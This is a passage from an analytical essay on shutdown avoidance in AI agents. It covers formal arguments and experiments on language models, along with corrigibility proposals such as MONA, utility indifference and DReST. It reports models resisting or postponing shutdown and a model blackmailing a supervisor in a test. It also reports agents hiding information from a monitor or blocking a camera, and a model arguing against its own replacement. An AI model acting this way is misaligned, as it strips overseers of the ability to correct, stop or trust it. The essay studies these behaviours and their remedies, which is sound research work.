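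Turner argues that the robot would refuse to press its own reward button. If he is right, the argument about agents that seize their own reward signal is weaker. But the robot would still have a reason to avoid shutdown, as did the robot that judged the future by its current reward function and had no reason to tamper. In a footnote, Turner's colleague Quintin Pope suggests that such a system might take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values.

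### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) allow for an agent that learns a goal other than its training reward, and they represent this goal as a reward function. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour optimal in the states it visited during training.

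They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the training-compatible set includes both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. Their argument has four steps:

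1. Take a training-compatible reward function under which shutting down is best.
2. Pick a state that the agent could visit again and again if it stayed on, and swap that state's reward with the reward for shutdown.
3. Neither state appeared in training, so the new reward function fits the training record as well as the old one did.
4. If the discount factor is high enough, staying on is now best.

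For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 8 once for shutting down and a reward of 3 each time it visits the other state. Suppose also that, after discounting, its repeated visits to that state are worth two immediate visits. Shutting down then gives a return of 8, and staying on gives 6. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down gives 3 and staying on gives 16.

If n different states can take part in such swaps, Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on, which is 90 per cent for nine states. A higher discount factor lets more states take part. For example, if the agent can first reach a state ten steps later than it could have shut down, and can return every ten steps, its visits together are worth more than one immediate visit only when γ is above 0.933.

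The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. It also assumes that the reward for being off arrives only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model of a terminal state, that reward repeats at every step. With a repeating reward, the swap is guaranteed to work only for a state that the agent can enter immediately and then occupy at every step.

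Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Thorstad considers this implausible, for much the same reason he objected to counting rearranged values. He argues that current AI systems, like people, learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, for example, won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one.

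This is a good objection to treating all compatible goals as equally likely, and Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice as a simplifying assumption. But CoinRun shows that a system can generalise from the wrong feature. Whether a system accepts shutdown in a new situation therefore depends on which features its training made important, and we can't determine that by counting compatible goals.

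### When a means becomes the goal

A system can learn the wrong goal if its reward function rewards a means as if it were an end. Developers often learn reward functions from people's choices, and people choose many things for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a standard way of learning from such choices can assign reward to the means.

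Their example has three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a final state with a large reward, and then starts again. Suppose the final reward is 20 and a full cycle takes 100 steps on average. Completing cycles then earns an average of 0.19 per step.

Suppose the learned reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state +1, because people value it as the way to the final state. Under this function, cycling earns 0.21 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and collects a true reward of −1 at every step.

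The error is small compared with the final reward of 20, but the agent can collect it at every step. If people tend to choose systems that stay available because available systems are useful, a learned reward function could likewise come to favour staying on for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues don't test this.

### A reward for finishing

Whether a language model gains anything by running longer depends on when its reward arrives. After training a model to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which each step may be as small as one token (a word or part of a word). At γ = 0.99 per token, the effective horizon would be only 100 tokens, so the reward for the final answer to a long problem would count for almost nothing at the start. Training methods for reasoning models therefore commonly leave out discounting within an answer.

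For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. When the model was trained on maths and coding problems, its main reward depended on whether the finished answer was correct. The algorithm compared the scores of several answers to the same problem and credited every part of an answer equally. The developers of closed models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 have disclosed much less about their rewards, so we can't assume they all use this arrangement.

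Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task correctly and no other reward, with no discounting. Its expected return is its probability of finishing correctly. Taking longer earns nothing in itself, but if the model is shut down before it finishes, it loses the reward. This gives the model an incentive to finish the task, which differs from a preference for a long stream of reward.

The table shows how the return changes in a run of at most 100 steps.

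| What happens | Reward of 1 for finishing | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs for 50 extra steps that don't help with the task | 0 | +50 |
| Somebody stops it after 50 steps, when it would otherwise have succeeded | −1 | −50 |
| Somebody stops it after 50 steps, when it has finished and received its reward | 0 | −50 |

With discounting, a reward for finishing favours speed. At γ = 0.99, finishing in 50 steps instead of 100 raises the return from 0.37 to 0.61.

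The completion incentive also grows as success becomes more likely. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of success at the start and a 95 per cent chance near the end, it loses almost twice as much expected reward from a late interruption as from an early one. With a reward per step and a fixed end, as we saw earlier, it loses less from a late interruption.

The two incentives become harder to separate when the return covers several tasks. Suppose a model has ten tasks, each with a reward of 1. If training treats each task as a separate episode, a shutdown between tasks doesn't reduce the return of any episode. If training treats all ten as one episode, a shutdown after the third task reduces the return by 7, even though it interrupts no task. Longer training episodes could therefore give a model a reason to keep running, even if it is rewarded only for completing tasks.

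### An early off-switch experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether learning agents would disable an interruption mechanism. An agent had to walk down a corridor to a goal worth +50, with a reward of −1 for each step and at most 100 steps per episode. On the way it crossed a square that had a 50 per cent chance of holding it in place until the episode ended. The agent could prevent this by taking a longer route over a button.

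Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button takes 12. Without discounting, the longer route gives 50 − 12 = 38. On the direct route, the agent gets 42 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −29. Even if an interruption ended the episode immediately after four steps, the direct route would average only 19. The agent gains from disabling the mechanism even though every extra step reduces its reward, so this is a completion incentive.

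Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with a discount factor of 0.99. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions. When the mechanism held Rainbow in place, it replaced the agent's chosen move with a different one, and Rainbow learned only about the replacement. It therefore never learned that its own choice would have failed to get it to the goal. Rainbow was indifferent only after a small change to the software made it learn from the move that actually took place.

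So ordinary trial and error can teach an agent to disable an interruption, but whether it does depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Leike and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same tiny world, where the agents had many chances to discover what the button did. In later experiments, language models found out about the shutdown from their instructions or surroundings, usually without having been trained on that test.

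### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

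Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent with a clearer instruction to comply even if the task was unfinished, and 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar setting, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around before complying. They ran 1,000 trials of each version.

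| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No instruction about priority, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

When the model failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning was that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. DeepMind concluded that the conflict between two instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. The models o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials, both when shutdown explicitly took priority and when it came after the task. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* later replicated the effect of the clearer instructions on o4-mini.

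The final row of the table comes closest to separating the completion incentive from a preference for running longer. A model that had finished its task could still have valued more time, but it never tried to get any. However, nobody had promised it further tasks, so the test doesn't show what it would do if it expected more rewards. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate in this setting could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

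The models may not have treated the shutdown as real. When Gemini received no advance instruction, a third of the trials in which it failed to comply included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. With the instruction, there were fewer failures, but 89 per cent of them included this speculation.

In the discussion below Google DeepMind's report, a critic argued that the researchers had described instrumental convergence rather than refuted it, since a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish a task is treating survival as a means. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning applied only to the assigned task. He saw little evidence that training had given the models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

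The critic is right, but the difference affects how long the incentive lasts. If a model avoids shutdown only to finish its current task, the incentive ends when the task is done, but it continues if the model's expected return includes rewards from many future tasks.

### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off records of AI systems at work partway through, inserted a request to shut down and asked a model to continue. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised person.

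They used 50 examples from each of three collections: software bugs to repair (SWE-bench Verified), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2) and recorded sessions with real software developers (SWE-chat). Testing each example with seven models, six versions of the request and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the tests on software bugs, 3.6 per cent on command-line jobs and 1.4 per cent on developer sessions.

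| Model | Software bugs | Command-line jobs | Developer sessions | Command-line jobs, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

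The last column comes from a smaller set of runs, with one interruption point per task and request. A model that ignores an unsigned request may be protecting its user from an impostor. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding a shutdown request in the data that a model was reading, where stopping would be a mistake. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 tests, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

But doubt about who sent the request can't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a request but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a repair it had finished.

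Some of the results fit the completion incentive. In all three collections, models complied most often when the request said the task had been cancelled, which leaves nothing to finish. In the developer sessions, they failed to comply with only 0.3 per cent of these requests, compared with 2.7 per cent of plain requests to stop. But the rate was almost as low, at 0.4 per cent, when the request said a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, so a request's wording or apparent authority may matter as much as the state of the task.

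The timing of the failures is mixed evidence that models had more to lose when they were close to finishing. On software bugs, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the record to 1.2 per cent near the end, as we would expect if they did. On command-line jobs, it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Much of that decline came from Qwen, which became less suspicious of the requests as the work went on.

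Biyani and colleagues also used a separate model to classify the reasons given for not stopping. In between 26 and 34 per cent of the classified failures in each collection, the tested model put the task first or said that it was nearly finished. In many others it gave no reason, including 52 per cent of those on software bugs. In 18.5 per cent of those on developer sessions, it agreed to stop but chose to postpone, which looks more like an error than resistance. Stated reasons can't establish what caused the behaviour, and a model that simply carries on with its work may be following a habit.

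The tests also count only one form of resistance, trying to keep working after a request to stop. They don't measure how often models would interfere with the means of shutting them down. Another system had often produced the earlier part of the record, and in the two benchmark collections the software didn't carry out the commands the model proposed.

### Self-preservation without reinforcement learning

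If maximising return were the only source of shutdown avoidance in language models, we would expect it to depend on reinforcement learning. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning increases shutdown avoidance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. But those results came from questionnaires, and choosing an answer that favours staying on doesn't show that a model has a motive to survive.

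Models can also learn to argue for their own continued operation without reinforcement learning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned to do this by imitating written examples. In one test, a model working as a university help-desk assistant argued against its replacement during an account migration. A judge scored its self-preservation at 8 out of 10 but found no refusal or deception. A model can therefore also pick up this behaviour from stories and essays about AI systems that resist shutdown.

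Instructions can also strengthen this tendency. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put models under threat and added a sentence that stressed their mission, their own value or their long-term interests. Each addition made every model tested choose risky options more often. Stressing the mission had the same effect as stressing long-term interests, so we can't tell from this result whether the models were protecting a task or their own future.

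### What the tests imply about dangerous systems

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will, unless developers intervene. He describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude then blackmailed the supervisor. But Thorstad denies that such results show future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

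He gives four reasons, based on Palisade's study. The task involved no significant harm, the evidence came from a single task in a single study, one model, Grok 4, accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions, and DeepMind's instructions removed the resistance in the models it tested. Biyani and colleagues' results weaken the single-task objection, since they found failures across three kinds of work and in several models. But the failures were mostly rare, and little beyond the task itself depended on whether the models stopped or continued.

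Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down changes what an agent has reason to do. His dog wants to eat unpleasant things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. Likewise, an agent that cares about what people want would treat an urgent request as information, as in *The Off-Switch Game*. Biyani and colleagues' tests suggest that models don't always comply even when given a reason. One request explained that a critical system had failed and needed the computing resources. On command-line jobs, models failed to comply with 6.1 per cent of these requests, one of the highest rates. When they gave a reason for not complying, it was usually doubt that the emergency was real.

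Uuk and colleagues judge the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that studies support it but have serious limitations. None of the 19 studies they reviewed gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use, and they probably included too many striking results because they chose studies partly for their influence. They add that better evidence about the most dangerous behaviour may be impossible to collect responsibly, since a fully realistic test would have to give a system a real chance to escape control.

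## Objectives that remove the preference for running longer

A designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can try to change its objective so that a premise of the argument no longer holds. Penalties, negative rewards and the goal of shutting down all do this but have the drawbacks described earlier. Other proposals shorten the agent's horizon, reward it for shutting down, stop it from comparing runs of different lengths, or make it uncertain about what it should maximise.

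### Short horizons

An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only if it gives some weight to what happens after the current step, and at γ = 0 it gives none. The expected return under a constant shutdown risk p is r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which equals r when γ = 0, whatever the value of p. The agent would therefore not give up any reward to reduce the risk, even if shutdown were certain after the current step.

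A milder change is to limit the return to one episode. If an episode has m steps, the agent maximises

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

and rewards in later episodes count for nothing. The agent then has no reason to survive into the next episode, but it still has a reason to keep running until the current one ends. If the reward is steady, this incentive weakens as the end approaches, as we saw with finite tasks. The limit also fails if the agent can make the episode longer.

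*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that maximises only the reward for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the reward it was trying to get. Seizing control of its reward signal might bring it the maximum reward in later episodes, but its objective doesn't include those rewards.

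The room isn't enough, because the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. BoMAI considers many possible models of the world and plans with the one that its experience makes most probable. A model could fit every reward so far and still wrongly treat reward as depending on events outside the room, which would give the agent a reason to influence those events. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less initial weight to models that need more memory, and they assume that a model with this flaw needs more memory than a correct one if it is to predict accurately. Under that assumption, they prove that with a severe enough penalty on memory, the agent will almost certainly eventually stop using such models for good. They also prove that it eventually collects reward at least as well as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes so the agent can learn from them.

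The proof doesn't show how long "eventually" takes. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. The full algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

Such an agent still has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the last step. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high reward. They reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. The agent also gains by giving convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, because it is rewarded before anyone acts on them. For example, it gets its reward for designing a bridge before anyone builds the bridge. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this fault by trial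 and error, but that is reassuring only if people check the design before they rely on it.

### Foresight from an overseer

A short horizon also removes useful planning. At γ = 0, the cleaning robot never recharges, because recharging gives no immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore the planning without making the agent care about its own future reward. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises

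immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent still ignores every later step, so any foresight comes from the overseer.

The table applies this to the cleaning robot on a low battery, with made-up values for approval.

| Action | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recharge | 0 | 2 | 2 |
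| Block the off switch | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The robot recharges because the overseer approves of recharging. It doesn't block the switch, even though blocking might lead to much more cleaning later. The method removes the agent's own reason to keep running, but not any reason the overseer supplies. If the overseer mistakenly gave blocking an approval of 3, the robot would block the switch.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a version of this. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current reward and approval. The MONA agent's incentive includes misleading whoever gives the approval.

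They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass | Got a lower training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the wording of the summary | Made decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
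| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the loan data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent avoided the penalty by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced that agent's score but left the MONA agent's score about the same.

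The box task, set in a small grid, most resembles avoiding shutdown. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so an agent can keep the episode running by blocking the camera. Each box adds 1 to the return, and each step reduces the return by 0.01. If pushing in one box took 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both took 25, the returns would be 0.9 and 1.75. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but fully myopic agents didn't. The approval came from a policy that already behaved as the researchers wanted, and most overseers couldn't give approval that good. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but some horizons still gave good results without any blocking.

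The overseer also has to base approval on how good a step looks in advance, not on what it led to. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality. Approval based on the reward an action eventually produced could likewise favour blocking an off switch.

MONA limits performance because agents can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers to the tests, and it doesn't remove long-term goals that a model picks up in other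 ways. A language model that learned, by imitating stories, to argue for its own survival could keep doing so after MONA training.

### Paying the agent to shut down

Another approach keeps the horizon unchanged but gives the agent a final reward at shutdown equal to what it expected from continuing, so it no longer gets more by running than by being off. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2010 and called it "utility indifference". Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015, and Koen Holtman developed it further in 2019.

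Suppose somebody is about to switch off an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step. If the agent carries on instead, its expected discounted return is 50.25.

| Payment at shutdown | Gain or loss from shutdown | What the agent has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10.25 | Give up to 10.25 of reward to prevent it |
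| 50.25 | 0 | Nothing either way |
| 60 | +9.75 | Give up to 9.75 of reward to bring it about |

The compensating reward an agent receives for being shut down must change with its prospects. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task. If it has a 50 per cent chance of success at the start, the correct compensating reward is 0.5. If the chance later rises to 95 per cent, a compensating reward of 0.5 would leave the model with a reason to resist shutdown. If the task goes badly and the chance falls to 10 per cent, the same reward would give it a reason to provoke shutdown.

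The figure of 50.25 is also correct only if the payment is a one-off. If the agent expects 50.25 at every future shutdown, carrying on is less risky than before and its value rises to 75.25, so 50.25 is now too little. To find a payment that works every time, set it equal to the value V of carrying on:

V = r + γ[(1 − p)V + pV] = r + γV, which gives V = r/(1 − γ).

With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, the value of running forever with no risk of shutdown. The shutdown risk p has cancelled out, so the agent plans as if nobody could ever switch it off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soares and his co-authors found this.

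An agent that plans this way has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep its off switch working. The robot would cut the switch's cable if that saved it one step on the way to a dirty floor, and it wouldn't give up any reward to repair a broken switch. As Thorstad summarises the criteria set by Soares and colleagues, an agent should tolerate correction and shutdown, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's control over it as it changes. Exact compensation gives the agent no reason to do the last three.

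### Interruptions the agent does not learn from

An agent that learns by trial and error resists shutdown only if it has learned that shutdown lowers its return. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied when a learning algorithm could avoid learning this from interruptions, which they modelled as a person temporarily overriding the agent's choice of action.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, respond differently. Both estimate the return from taking each action in each state, and both update the estimate after every step. They move it towards the reward just received plus γ times an estimate for the next state:

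- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes there.

Suppose a robot can work indoors for a reward of 6, or go out to a yard and load boxes for a reward of 10. Half the time, a person in the yard overrides the robot and sends it home, which gives a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning values going to the yard at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the best action there is still to load boxes. Sarsa's estimate averages 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because half of the actions it learns from are trips home. So the Sarsa robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. It can avoid learning this if its update uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

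Orseau and Armstrong showed that algorithms such as Q-learning can still learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, as long as people don't interrupt too often. This fits the corridor experiment described earlier, in which the agent that became indifferent to interruptions was Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning.

This only works for interruptions that override an action. If shutdown is a state in the environment with no further reward, a Q-learning agent learns to avoid it, just as it would learn that a flat battery stops the robot cleaning. Thornley and colleagues say the method doesn't work with policy gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly and include many of those used to train language models. They also note that an agent that never earned reward by avoiding shutdown in training might still avoid shutdown later if it generalises badly.

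### No preference between long and short runs

Discounted return ranks all possible runs, whatever their length, so a long run with a high return always ranks above a short one with a low return. Thornley proposes that an agent should instead have preferences only between runs of the same length. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one complete run from start to shutdown. Maximising the average reward while running wouldn't meet this condition, because it can favour a shorter run over a longer one.

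Thornley's agent prefers a short run with five coins to an equally short run with three, but has no preference between either of these and a long run. This lack of preference can't be indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the long run and each of the short runs, consistency would require it to be indifferent between three coins and five. Its preferences therefore can't be represented by giving each run a single number.

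Thornley and his co-authors define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. So if an agent that satisfies POST can choose with certainty how long it runs, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

Outside a simple game, an agent can usually change only the chance of an early shutdown. Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, an agent that satisfies POST won't give up reward to change that chance. Under his rule, the agent scores each option by adding up how well it would do at every possible run length, without weighting the lengths by their probability.

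| Option | Chance of a short run | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the off switch alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Block the off switch | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

An agent that maximises expected score blocks the shutdown switch, but Thornley's agent behaves as though it cannot affect when it shuts down. It leaves the switch alone because blocking it would lower its score by one unit whether the run is short or long.

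The argument assumes that it would be foolish to let a coin decide between two options and then give something up to bias the coin, and that resisting shutdown always means giving something up. If the agent could block the switch without giving anything up, both options in the table would have the same sum, and the rule would give it no reason to leave the switch alone. Agents might also create other agents to carry on their work. In a discussion of the proposal, one of its supporters accepts that POST alone doesn't rule this out if it would help at every length, but argues that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide it from people.

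### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues train for this with a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and can't remember earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of lengths available, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same basic reward, so the agent no longer earns more from a long run just because more coins are available.

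The factor with λ reduces the reward for repeating a length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the factor is 1 in the first round. In the second round, it is 0.949 for choosing the same length again and 1.054 for switching. An agent that always chooses the long run gets a total of 1.949 over the two rounds. An agent that could remember its last choice would alternate, but one without a memory does best by choosing each length half the time, which gives an average total of 2.001. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

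An agent's "usefulness" score is the share of the available coins that it collects, given the length it chose. Its "neutrality" score measures how random its choice of length is. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.

In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents with an ordinary reward for coins nearly always pressed the button, so they preferred the longer run even in this tiny environment. DReST agents pressed it about half the time. After the same amount of training, DReST agents scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents scored 0.20 and 0.94.

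Designers of a real system couldn't calculate m exactly. To test how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between one tenth and ten times as much as the other.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many such grids and tested them on new ones.

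| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids but less useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In a separate test, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 91 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 47 per cent of the time after DReST.

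A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, used larger models and tested whether models that choose randomly between run lengths also refuse to accept a lower score at every length in order to make a longer run more likely. Each of 500 test questions offered the model this trade, which raised its expected score, like blocking the switch in the earlier table.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Questions where influencing shutdown was the most likely answer |
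|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before DReST | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after DReST | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before DReST | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after DReST | 23% | 0% |

The training questions involved no uncertainty about the length of a run, so the models applied what they had learned to a new kind of choice. But a model that influences shutdown 23 or 30 per cent of the time is far from reliable. Llama also became more reluctant to influence shutdown than the researchers intended, avoiding it even when it improved the score at every length and Thornley's rule would favour it. All these models chose between written options, and none had a real off switch or a long task to protect.

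### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better for good reasons, and that a neutral agent gives up much of the benefit. Suppose a short run offers 2 coins and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 100, while a neutral agent collects 51 on average. Both score 1 for usefulness, because the measure compares an agent only with others that ran for the same length. The loss has no upper limit, since the long run could offer any number of coins.

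Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley answers that an agent outside such games would work as well as one that was certain it couldn't affect its own shutdown. If people decide how long the agent runs, ignoring that decision needn't make it worse at its job.

However, people don't cause every shutdown, and a neutral robot's behaviour depends on whether a flat battery counts as one. Suppose the cleaning robot faces a small risk of shutdown at every step, so that its run could have any length up to some limit. If a flat battery ends the run, a robot that never recharges cleans about twice as much in a run of any given length as one that recharges at every second step. A neutral robot would therefore let its battery run flat. If only people can end the run, a flat battery means many steps without reward, so recharging gives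 the higher score in all but the shortest runs. The designers would have to train the agent on the second definition and make sure it learned it.

Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup in case training gives an agent the wrong goals. They concede that it would be a poor backup if it were as hard to instil as the right goals. They expect neutrality to be easier to instil because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward correctly, but they haven't yet compared how hard the two are to instil.

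### Uncertainty about the goal

The last proposal changes what shutdown means to the agent. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a range of possible values and their probabilities. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, and it has three choices:

- It can act straight away, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values.
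- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the person decide.

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Letting the person decide is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. The better of the other two choices is worth max(E[U], 0), so the gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

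Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Deferring has an expected value of 8, because the person prevents the harmful cases. In the original argument, the agent got less from being off than from running. Here the person switches the robot off only when running would be worse by the robot's own standard, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch and a reason to keep it working.

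As the robot becomes more certain, the gain shrinks and the robot tolerates fewer mistakes by the person. In the table, U is still either 10 or −20, and the last column gives the probability that the person makes the wrong decision.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Gain from deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
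| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | Any |

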